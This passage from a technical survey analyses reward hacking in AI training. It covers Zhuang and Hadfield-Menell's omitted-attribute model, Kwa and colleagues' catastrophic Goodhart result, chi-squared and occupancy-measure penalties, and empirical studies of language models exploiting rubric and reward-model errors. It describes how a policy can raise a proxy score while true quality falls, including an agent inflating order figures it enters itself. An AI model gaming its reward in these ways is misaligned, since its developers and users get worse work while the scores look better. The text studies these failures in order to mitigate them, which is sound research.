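2. Starting from $s^*$, take a little from the omitted attribute and spend it on a rewarded one. This raises the proxy. It is possible only if the omitted attribute is not already at its minimum, which is why the minimum has to be low enough.
3. The highest attainable proxy value is therefore above anything available with utility of at least $u$. An agent that gets close enough to that value must have utility below $u$.

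The condition fails if the trade is always worthwhile. Neth gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization* with the constraint $x + y \le 5$, true utility $x + 2y$ and a proxy of $y$ alone. Every unit moved from $x$ to $y$ raises true utility, so optimising the proxy does no harm.

In the paper's illustration, utility can fall only so far. A recommendation system has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. For every pair of attributes used as the proxy, utility eventually falls below its starting value. But if the proxy is the sum of two attributes, it is highest when each of them is about 7.1 and the other two are zero. Utility is then about 14.1, out of a possible 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that this example meets the theorem's conditions, but the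 theorem requires the constrained quantity to rise with each attribute, and a sum of squares does not do so when an attribute is below zero.

### Choosing a point in a fixed set

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer asked how the agent relates to reinforcement learning and bandit problems. In the paper's model, the agent can take any continuous path through the feasible states over time, and there are no transition probabilities or discounting.

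The proof above needs little from the path. It uses the feasible set, the two utilities, and the fact that the proxy approaches its maximum. The agent's speed and the order in which it visits states don't matter. The converse, which shows that the guarantee fails without compactness, does construct a path, which zigzags between states with utility of at least $u$ while the proxy climbs to its highest value. It needs this path only because the model requires continuous movement. An agent that made a single choice could pick one of those states directly.

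The theorem is therefore about static optimisation under a constraint and doesn't depend on actions changing later states. For a bandit, we can read "time" as training progress and the state as the attributes of the completion that the model currently favours. In multi-turn training, the dynamics help determine which combinations of attributes are feasible, but the rest of the argument is the same.

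### One completion with limited space

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't apply their model to language models, but it is easy to do so. Suppose a reply has a maximum length, so accurate detail and warnings compete for space. A reward model that scores only the detail will tend to give higher scores to replies with fewer warnings. This is the same direction of effect as in their model, but their result that the loss can be unlimited does not carry over to language models.

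**Attributes have minimums.** A reply cannot contain fewer than zero warnings, so if a reply with none is only somewhat worse, the loss from removing warnings is limited.

**With a length limit, there are finitely many completions.** The true reward of the worst one, if finite, is a lower bound. Small exchanges may also be impossible. If removing a ten-word warning does not free enough space for another useful fact, the model gains nothing by removing it, so even the result that omitted attributes fall to their minimum may not hold.

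**True reward may be bounded below.** Neth points out that this would violate the theorem's compactness assumption. If true reward never falls below some value, then for any $u$ under that value the set in the theorem contains every state with $C(s) \le 0$, including states with arbitrarily negative attributes.

If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a proxy can cost at most 1 per prompt in the bandit, or 10 per episode over many turns with a discount factor of 0.9. (Mistaken scores in the reward model can still be unbounded, which is a separate problem.)

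A bounded loss can still leave the principal worse off than before. Neth replaces compactness with a condition called *Actual Balance*, which requires that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and that every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Optimising the proxy to convergence then lowers utility, even if utility is bounded. The support system satisfies this condition if checking can fall to 1 minute, because utility drops from 7.38 to 4.60. If a rule requires at least 30 minutes of checking, optimising the proxy raises utility to 7.65. This condition seems more useful in practice than the original, because it compares the outcome with doing nothing.

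Including every attribute in the proxy is not enough either. If the proxy for the support system were $9\ln a + \ln c$, the agent would spend 90 minutes on answering and 10 on checking, and true utility would be 6.80, again below its starting value. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, proved a general version of this result for bounded attributes. For any state in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing, some proxy that rises with every attribute will lead the agent to that state, however little the principal values it. The theorem does not estimate how often training produces such proxies.

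Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed this kind of trade in single-turn training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, each with its own list of criteria. A second model judged which criteria a response met, and these judgments determined a reward between 0 and 1. In the lists they analysed, about 90% of the weight was on criteria for including something, and about 9% was on criteria for being correct or leaving something out.

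Three stronger models then compared the trained model's responses with the original model's, without being given the criteria. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. These judges chose the original model on 78% of prompts, but chose the trained model on 86% when they used the criteria.

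The result fits the model of omitted attributes, except that length was not the scarce resource, since responses became much longer. Conciseness was one of the attributes that the reward largely ignored. The judges were also language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence about the cause as correlational.

Giving an agent more tools may make omissions harder to avoid. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) also have an agent divide a fixed budget between aspects of quality, only some of which affect its evaluation. They assume that each tool adds at least one aspect, and that a fixed share of pairs of tools add another. If every pair does, 10 tools give at least 55 aspects and 100 tools give at least 5,050. A team that can evaluate three aspects per tool would then cover at most 55% of them with 10 tools and 6% with 100. These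 percentages don't account for how much each aspect matters, and many of the aspects added by pairs may matter very little.

### Holding the omitted attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy lets the objective refer to the full state. The agent must keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the proxy is the true utility with those values filled in. The proxy then equals the true utility in every state the agent is allowed to reach, so increasing the proxy increases true utility by the same amount.

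This is safe but can be very restrictive. The support system starts with all 100 minutes in use, so if checking must stay at 80 minutes, the agent cannot improve anything. If the system instead started with 20 minutes on answering, 50 on checking and 30 unused, the agent could raise answering to 50.

To keep the attributes that the proxy left out constant, the designer also has to specify or measure them. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that keeping them constant makes sense only in a static environment. If a tree is growing and its height is not in the proxy, the agent would have to keep cutting the tree back. A single-turn version would require each reply to be as cautious as the reference model's. This avoids the problem of a changing environment, but the designer still needs a measure of caution.

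### Updating the proxy

In the second remedy, the human looks at the state at regular intervals and either gives the agent a new proxy or switches it off. This fails if the agent may waste resources, because it could destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one. The plan with the best worst case is then to switch the agent off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which reduces omitted attributes only to improve rewarded ones.

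At each review, the human rewards the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*,

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

which is the utility gained per unit of resources. For the support system, the sensitivity is $1/20 = 0.05$ for answering and $1/80 = 0.0125$ for checking, so the human should reward answering. Near the current state, any increase in this proxy then raises true utility. The guarantee lasts until the next review if the agent cannot leave that neighbourhood in the meantime, which limits its speed multiplied by the time between reviews.

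From the starting split, the agent can move just under 60 minutes to answering before utility falls back to its starting level. If it moves 10 minutes a day, the human has to review it within six days. Once the split is 40 to 60, the margin is only 20 minutes, so the human has to review it again within two days. At an equal split, the sensitivities are equal and the human should stop.

To calculate sensitivities, the human needs to know $U$ and $C$, at least locally. A reviewer noted that someone who knew $U$ could use it as the reward. Neth proposes a less demanding version in which people need only notice whether things are getting better or worse, and when things get worse, they stop and try another proxy. This version does not guarantee improvement, and harm that appears late can go unnoticed for a long time.

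The closest practice in language-model training is iterated RLHF, in which developers collect new preferences on the latest model's responses, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Labellers need not list attributes or calculate sensitivities, because their choice between two responses reflects whatever they notice. If they notice that the model has started to leave out warnings, they can penalise the omission in the next round, but errors they cannot detect remain outside the objective.

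Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of RLHF with a small language model, using a larger reward model in place of human labellers. After the first round, the true score became negative when the policy moved far from its starting point. After four rounds with restarts from the original model, the true score stayed positive at similar distances. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained. Training the reward model on the data from all rounds worked best. Models that continued from the previous round's policy often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation.

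Developers can also update written criteria during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that finds new criteria by comparing pairs of responses. It improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written criteria alone. However, updating the criteria makes scores from different stages of training hard to compare, because a higher score may only reflect a changed standard (*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, 2026).

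### Actions that cannot be undone

Restarting works in iterated RLHF because developers keep the original model and a bad reply to one training prompt does not affect the next. Multi-turn training in a simulator has the same advantage if developers can reset the simulator, but an agent that works with real customers and databases lacks it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which developers can always cut back to an earlier point, from its changes to the outside world, which they can only partly reverse.

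Suppose the support system could never move time from answering back to checking. A human who reviewed it at a split of 70 to 30 could prevent further losses but could not get back to the optimum, so the review would have to come by the time the split was equal. An action such as deleting a database can also take the agent out of the safe neighbourhood in one step. No schedule of later reviews is frequent enough to prevent that, so a human has to approve the action before it happens.

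*Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes a gate of this kind, which sorts tool calls into five classes of reversibility and by default requests approval for three of them. Even an action that seems reversible can do damage, as when restoring a file from a saved copy erases a colleague's later work. Tools for undoing actions are also uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and reversal of outside effects such as payments in even fewer.

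*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyses how often an agent must ask for help to avoid irreparable mistakes. In its model, the agent tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding such a mistake in each round. A 99.9% chance of safety on each of 1,000 actions leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake throughout. The paper proves that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class learnable by standard online methods, the agent can ask less and less often and still come close to the mentor's level of safety.

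## Staying close to the original model when reward errors are extreme (Kwa and colleagues, 2024)

Single-turn RLHF usually guards against an imperfect proxy with a KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to its reference policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how reward changes as the model moves away from that policy. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. As the KL divergence grew, the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimisation. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score roughly followed $d(a - b\ln d)$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that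 learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

More preference data delays the fall, but the delay grows slowly as data is added. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the best score by about 40%. Their theory implies that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

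These curves describe typical runs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can badly hack the reward despite a small KL divergence from the original model if the reward model's errors are extreme enough.

### Heavy and light tails

Kwa and colleagues split the proxy reward $U$ into the true reward $V$, which they call utility, and an error $X$:

$$U = V + X.$$

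Each of these has a distribution over the completions that the reference policy writes. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that $e^{\lambda t}\Pr(X>t)$ goes to infinity for every $\lambda > 0$, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while a distribution with $\Pr(X>t) = 1/t^2$ is heavy-tailed. The chance of exceeding 100 is one in 10,000 with the $1/t^2$ tail, but about $10^{-43}$ with the exponential tail $e^{-t}$.

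A model with a length limit has finitely many completions, so their rewards are bounded and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range.

### A high proxy reward at almost no KL cost

Theorem 1 starts from any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. It shows that another distribution can have a mean as high as we like and a KL divergence from the first as small as we like. To construct it, choose a high threshold $t$ and multiply the probability of every reward above $t$ by the same factor, so that their total probability becomes $c/t$. Then scale down the rest to compensate. Rewards above $t$ are worth at least $t$ each, so they contribute at least $c$ to the mean. The KL divergence is roughly

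$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\Pr(X>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the whole expression goes to zero as the threshold rises.

The table shows this for a proxy reward that is always at least 1 and has the tail $1/t^2$, with $c = 10$. KL divergence is in nats, units based on natural logarithms.

| Threshold $t$ | Chance of exceeding it, before | After | Rise in mean proxy reward | KL divergence | Largest possible rise in mean true reward |
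|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 19.8 | 0.60 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 20.0 | 0.082 | 0.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20.0 | 0.00015 | 0.017 |

The proof guarantees a rise of about 10, because it counts every reward above $t$ as just $t$. With this tail, rewards above $t$ average $2t$, so the actual rise is about 20. A larger $c$ would give a larger rise, and the KL divergence would still go to zero.

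The last column assumes that the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. It illustrates Theorem 2, which says that a small KL divergence allows only a small change in the mean of a light-tailed reward. To see why, let $K$ be the KL divergence of a policy $\pi$ from the reference policy. For any $\lambda > 0$,

$$\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi V - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}} V\big) \;\le\; K + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\lambda (V - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}V)}.$$

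For a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the last term is $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$, and the best choice of $\lambda$ gives a rise of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Aouad and colleagues use this argument to explain why the gold score at first grows with the square root of the KL divergence. For a heavy-tailed reward, the last term is infinite for every $\lambda$, so the inequality doesn't limit the rise. A reward with the exponential tail $e^{-t}$ is still light-tailed. Raising the chance that it exceeds $t$ to $10/t$ takes a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however high $t$ is.

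Theorem 3 extends the construction from distributions of rewards to language-model policies. If the true reward is light-tailed but errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no KL divergence from the reference policy and a true reward no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The result doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward. In the last row of the table, the policy produces one extreme reply in 100,000 and otherwise behaves like the reference policy.

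### What the penalised optimum looks like

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training with a KL penalty is more likely to make both the proxy reward and the KL divergence very large. The formula for the optimal policy, $\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, supports this. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain reply once in a million times, the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 1,000, and every other reply gets 0. The optimal policy writes the faulty reply about 2% of the time with $\beta = 100$ and 99.8% of the time with $\beta = 50$. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, the weights $e^{r/\beta}$ have an infinite average under the reference policy, so no optimal policy exists for any $\beta$.

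Trainers can also cap the KL divergence at a fixed limit. Kwa and colleagues expect the true reward to then fall back to about its original level. Once the proxy reward is large, the policy gains more proxy reward by making its rare hacks more extreme than by keeping its ordinary replies good.

Bounding the reward would prevent catastrophic Goodhart but can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits and losses are heavy-tailed. If the designer clips the reward, the agent has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

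### Light-tailed errors

Theorem 4 gives the favourable case. If the true reward and the error are both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero. The formal statement leaves out a condition that the paper's discussion makes clear, namely that the error must be independent of the true reward. (The tails must also be thinner than exponential, or the optimum no longer exists once $\beta$ is small.)

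The weight on each reply is a product of two factors, $e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$, and when $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of $V$. Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and normal, each with variance 1. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy raises the true reward by 1 and the error by 1, at a KL divergence of 1 nat. With $\beta = 0.1$, it raises each by 10, at 100 nats. In this example, true reward makes up half of the gain in proxy reward, whatever the strength of the penalty.

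This does not match what Gao and colleagues observed, since their gold scores eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors of those reward models depended on the true reward. They also show that a weaker condition than independence is not enough. Suppose $V$ is normal with variance 1. Replies with $V$ between −1 and 1 have errors with mean zero and variance 4, while all other replies are scored correctly. The proxy is then right on average at every level of true reward. But the highest scores go to mediocre replies with large errors, so with stronger optimisation the average true reward tends to 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but large proxy scores favour the top of the range from −1 to 1.)

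Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out the case in which $V$ and $X$ are jointly normal with covariance $c$. For each extra point of proxy reward, the average true reward changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V) + c}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X) + 2c}.$$

If the true reward varies more than the error, it always rises with the proxy. But if the true reward has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5, the true reward falls by 0.25 for every point the proxy gains. Light tails therefore do not prevent reward hacking if the proxy tends to overrate the worst replies the most.

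The same paper gives an example in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger when the true reward is smaller. Optimising the proxy then pushes the true reward to its minimum, which is worse than catastrophic Goodhart, where the true reward returns to the reference level. This builds on *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), which separately proved that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tail of its error.

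### Measured tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B, on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The Pythia model's scores were roughly normally distributed. Starling's were harder to classify, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution and one outlier. On 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat, Starling's scores were roughly normal.

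Random samples contain few extreme cases, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored about 2.6 points above Llama's average, but Llama would write it with a probability of only about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that used it in 1% of replies would raise the average score by only 0.026 points, with a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats. With the same divergence, a policy could instead give only replies that score in the top 1 in about 600,000 of Llama's ordinary replies. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out more extreme scores.

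Newer measurements also suggest that reward-model scores have light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined scores from a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, on competition mathematics problems. The distributions had irregular shapes overall, but a normal curve fitted their top 20% well. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts.

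Such measurements are easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, points out that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable across thresholds. In Zhou's study of a toxicity classifier, the scores for four language models' outputs at first appeared very heavy-tailed. But these scores were probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, and the heavy tails disappeared after Zhou converted them to log-odds. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates tails for rewards between 0 and 1 by measuring how closely the scores cluster near 1. A "heavy tail" in that sense can occur with a bounded reward and does not meet the conditions of Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

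These studies measure the proxy reward, but the favourable theorem is about the error and its relation to the true reward. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) comes closer to measuring these, because it uses mathematics and programming problems whose answers can be checked. Six reward models scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong responses often varied more.

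This matters for *best-of-$n$* sampling, in which a model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong responses are normal, with means $\mu_c > \mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c < \sigma_w$. With few samples, the higher mean of the correct responses wins. With many, the best wrong response tends to score higher than the best correct one. Yano and colleagues estimate that the two are level after about $n^\star$ samples, where

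$$\ln n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, $n^\star$ is about 3,000, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 7 nats. Both distributions are light-tailed, but accuracy still collapses if $n$ is large enough. For current reward models, this kind of dependence seems a more likely cause of overoptimisation than heavy tails.

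### Chance events that a policy cannot make more likely

Theorem 3 applies to MDPs with deterministic transitions in which the return depends only on the final state. Writing a completion token by token fits this description. The policy can produce any distribution over completions by choosing each token with the right probability given the text so far, so it can raise the probability of exactly those completions that have extreme scores. The theorem is therefore in effect a result about the bandit, although it is stated for an MDP.

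Even when training is treated as a bandit problem, the policy doesn't choose the prompt. The proof leaves out the prompt's probability, so strictly speaking it covers only one prompt at a time. If some prompts receive enormous scores whatever the reply, the proxy reward may be heavy-tailed overall, but no policy can exploit this.

Kwa and colleagues don't analyse environments with random replies, but their construction can fail there for the same reason. The probability of a conversation is the product of the model's action probabilities and the customer's reply probabilities:

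$$\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(x_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The policy can change only the first factor at each turn. Consider two sales agents:

- The first agent's reward is the size of the customer's order, which has a $1/t^2$ tail regardless of what the agent writes. Every policy has the same average return, so there is nothing to exploit.
- The second agent enters the order size itself through a tool call, and its reward is the number it enters. If the reference policy's entries have a $1/t^2$ tail, the agent can enter huge numbers slightly more often, and every row of the table above applies.

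Under the reference policy, the two agents have identical distributions of returns, so a designer can't tell from the tail of the return whether the KL penalty will fail. When the agent acts once and the environment then responds at random, the relevant quantity is the expected return of each action, $Q(a) = \mathbb{E}[r\mid a]$. A policy's average return is the average of $Q(a)$ over its actions, so this is a bandit with $Q$ as its reward. Theorem 1 applies if $Q(a)$ is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. For the first agent, $Q$ is the same for every action, so it is not heavy-tailed.

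Over several turns, an exploit may need both a chance event and a deliberate action. Suppose a loophole worth 1,000 points opens only when a customer sends a certain message, which happens in one conversation in 10,000. No policy can gain more than 0.1 points per conversation from it, but using it can add very little KL divergence from the reference policy. If the reference policy takes the loophole once in a million opportunities, always taking it adds 13.8 nats at each opportunity, which averages only 0.0014 nats per conversation.

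Random replies also break the closed-form optimum. If we multiplied the probability of each whole conversation by $e^{\text{return}/\beta}$, we would be making lucky customer replies more likely, which no policy can do. The correct optimum needs a value function $W$, calculated backwards from the end of the conversation. Without discounting,

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + W(s')\big], \qquad W(s) = \beta \ln \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},$$

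$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-W(s))/\beta}.$$

When transitions are deterministic and the reward comes only at the end, the values of the intermediate states cancel and leave the bandit formula for whole completions, but these values do not cancel when replies are random.

For example, suppose the earlier choice is between a cautious opening, always worth 1, and a bold one, worth 3 or 0. The bold one now succeeds only 30% of the time, averaging 0.9. If the reference policy uses both equally often and $\beta = 0.5$, the true optimum uses the bold opening 45% of the time. Reweighting whole conversations would raise this to 94%, but that result requires bold openings to succeed 99% of the time instead of 30%. The bandit formula therefore gives too much weight to gambles when applied to conversations whose outcomes depend partly on chance.

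### Coverage and the chi-squared penalty

Other penalties give stronger guarantees in the bandit. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study a true reward that is bounded, so their concern is missing data and not extreme rewards. A reward model learns from replies that the reference policy wrote, and it may be badly wrong about replies that the reference policy rarely writes. They measure how well the data cover a policy $\pi$ by the *coverage coefficient*

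$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The coefficient $C^\pi$ is 1 for the reference policy and higher for policies that concentrate on replies the reference policy rarely produces. If the reward model's root-mean-square error is $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's replies, its average absolute error on the replies of $\pi$ is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this bound is 0.14 when the coefficient is 2 and 1 when it is 100.

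A low KL divergence does not guarantee good coverage. For the hacked policies in the table above, the KL divergence falls towards zero as the threshold rises, but the coverage coefficient stays at about 101.

Huang and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the *chi-squared divergence*, which is equivalent to penalising $C^\pi$. Their algorithm, χPO, slightly changes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the closed-form KL optimum to train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. With $n$ comparisons and a suitable penalty strength, χPO falls short of any chosen policy $\pi$ by at most a constant times $\sqrt{C^\pi/n}$. It can therefore do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. For ordinary DPO, the corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could learn.

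The guarantee has several conditions:

- people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two true rewards sets the odds of preferring one reply;
- the compared replies come from the reference policy;
- the model can represent the optimal policy under the new penalty;
- the rewards implied by the policies are bounded.

The constant also grows exponentially with the range of the true reward, so the guarantee is weak when rewards vary widely.

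An example in the paper shows the difference between the penalties. Half of the time, the reference policy produces a safe reply worth 0.5. It produces a good reply worth 1 and a bad reply worth 0 with probability $1/(2n)$ each, and otherwise produces a useless reply worth 0. With $n$ comparisons, there is a fair chance that neither rare reply appears in the data, so the reward model may swap their rewards. If it does, for $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.072$, the KL optimum produces the bad reply about half of the time. With the mixed penalty used by χPO, the optimum produces it only 0.8% of the time, even at $\beta = 0.032$. A stronger KL penalty would help in this example, but Huang and colleagues also construct a more elaborate one in which no strength of KL penalty works well.

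Penalising coverage also helps against many heavy-tailed rewards. If the proxy reward has finite variance under the reference policy, its mean can rise by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{C^\pi - 1}$. The $1/t^2$ tail falls just outside this result because its variance is infinite. Zhang, Li and colleagues proved similar limits for *Rényi divergences*, a family that includes a version of the chi-squared penalty. Their theorem covers heavy tails such as $e^{-\sqrt{t}}$, but not power laws such as $1/t^2$.

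They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a proxy reward made heavy-tailed by raising its scores to a high power. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, whereas with Rényi penalties of order 2 and above, it usually rose and then levelled off. The same difference appeared when they left the scores unaltered and trained a policy to exploit weaknesses in a reward model. Both experiments used another reward model, not a person, as the evaluator.

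These guarantees become much weaker over many turns. The customer's reply probabilities cancel in the ratio between two policies, so we can define coverage for whole conversations. But coverage multiplies across turns, whereas KL divergence adds. If the coefficient is 2 at every turn, regardless of what happened earlier, it reaches 1,024 after ten turns. If the guarantee is proportional to $\sqrt{C^\pi/n}$, matching the single-turn guarantee would then take 512 times as many compared conversations, even if the range of rewards did not grow.

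## Penalties on actions and penalties on visited states (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024)

The usual KL penalty compares the action probabilities of two policies. Over a long episode, small changes in these probabilities can add up and take an agent to states it would otherwise rarely visit. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore proposed penalising changes in the occupancy measure, which describes how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. They proved that this penalty can guarantee an improvement in true reward, and that penalties on action probabilities can't do so in general. In single-turn RLHF, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

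### Correlation under the reference policy

Under Skalse and colleagues' strict definition, nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable. Laidlaw and colleagues instead judge a proxy $\tilde R$ by its correlation with the true reward $R$ under one reference policy, which they call the base policy. The proxy is *$r$-correlated* if this correlation, taken over state-action pairs drawn from the reference policy's occupancy measure, is $r > 0$. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. The proxy is *hackable* if this happens for a policy that maximises proxy return.

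*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* describes the reference policy as the behaviour that a designer had in mind when writing the reward, or that produced the data used to learn it. The proxy can be arbitrarily wrong about behaviour that never occurs under this policy. A learned reward satisfies the definition if it is accurate enough on the reference policy's behaviour. For example, if its mean squared error on that behaviour is at most 20% of the variance of the true reward, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.8.

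The two definitions differ on the earlier example with three completions, where the true rewards were 0, 1 and 3 and the proxy rewards were 0, 2 and 3. If the reference policy writes each completion equally often, the correlation between the true and proxy rewards is 0.93. The proxy is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. It is not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, because the policy with the highest proxy return always writes the best completion.

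In a bandit, a high correlation between the proxy and true rewards can mislead because it is computed across all prompts together. Suppose, in an example not from the paper, that two prompts are equally common and the reference policy chooses evenly between two replies to each. The true rewards are 11 and 9 on the easy prompt, and 1 and −1 on the hard one. The proxy swaps the scores of the two replies to each prompt. The correlation is still 0.92, because both rewards are much higher on the easy prompt, but optimising the proxy always selects the worse reply and lowers the true return from 5 to 4.

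As the earlier bandit result showed, adding a separate constant to the reward for each prompt doesn't change how it ranks policies. If we subtract each prompt's average from both rewards, the correlation between them becomes −1, which reveals the problem. In an MDP, subtracting a separate average for each state can change the ranking, because the policy affects which states come up.

### A lower bound on true reward

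From here on, "return" means the return multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Let $p$ be a policy's gain in proxy return over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the proxy reward under the reference policy. Let $g$ be its gain in true return, measured in standard deviations of the true reward in the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 covers every policy that takes only those state-action pairs that have some chance of occurring under the reference policy:

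$$g \ge \frac{p-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})}}{r}.$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})$ is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{ref}}$ over the new policy's state-action pairs, minus one. In a bandit, it equals Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient minus one.

The proof has three steps:

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and call them $Z$ and $\tilde Z$. The difference $\tilde Z - rZ$ then has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$.
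2. Under the new policy, the average of this difference is $\sum(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{ref}})(\tilde Z-rZ)$. Write each term as the product of $\sqrt{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\,(\tilde Z-rZ)$ and $(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{ref}})/\sqrt{\mu_{\text{ref}}}$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products, shows that the average is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$.
3. The rescaled proxy gain therefore exceeds $r$ times the rescaled true gain by at most this amount. Rearranging gives the theorem.

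The argument requires only two distributions and two rewards. The dynamics affect only which occupancy measures are possible, so the theorem holds unchanged in the bandit.

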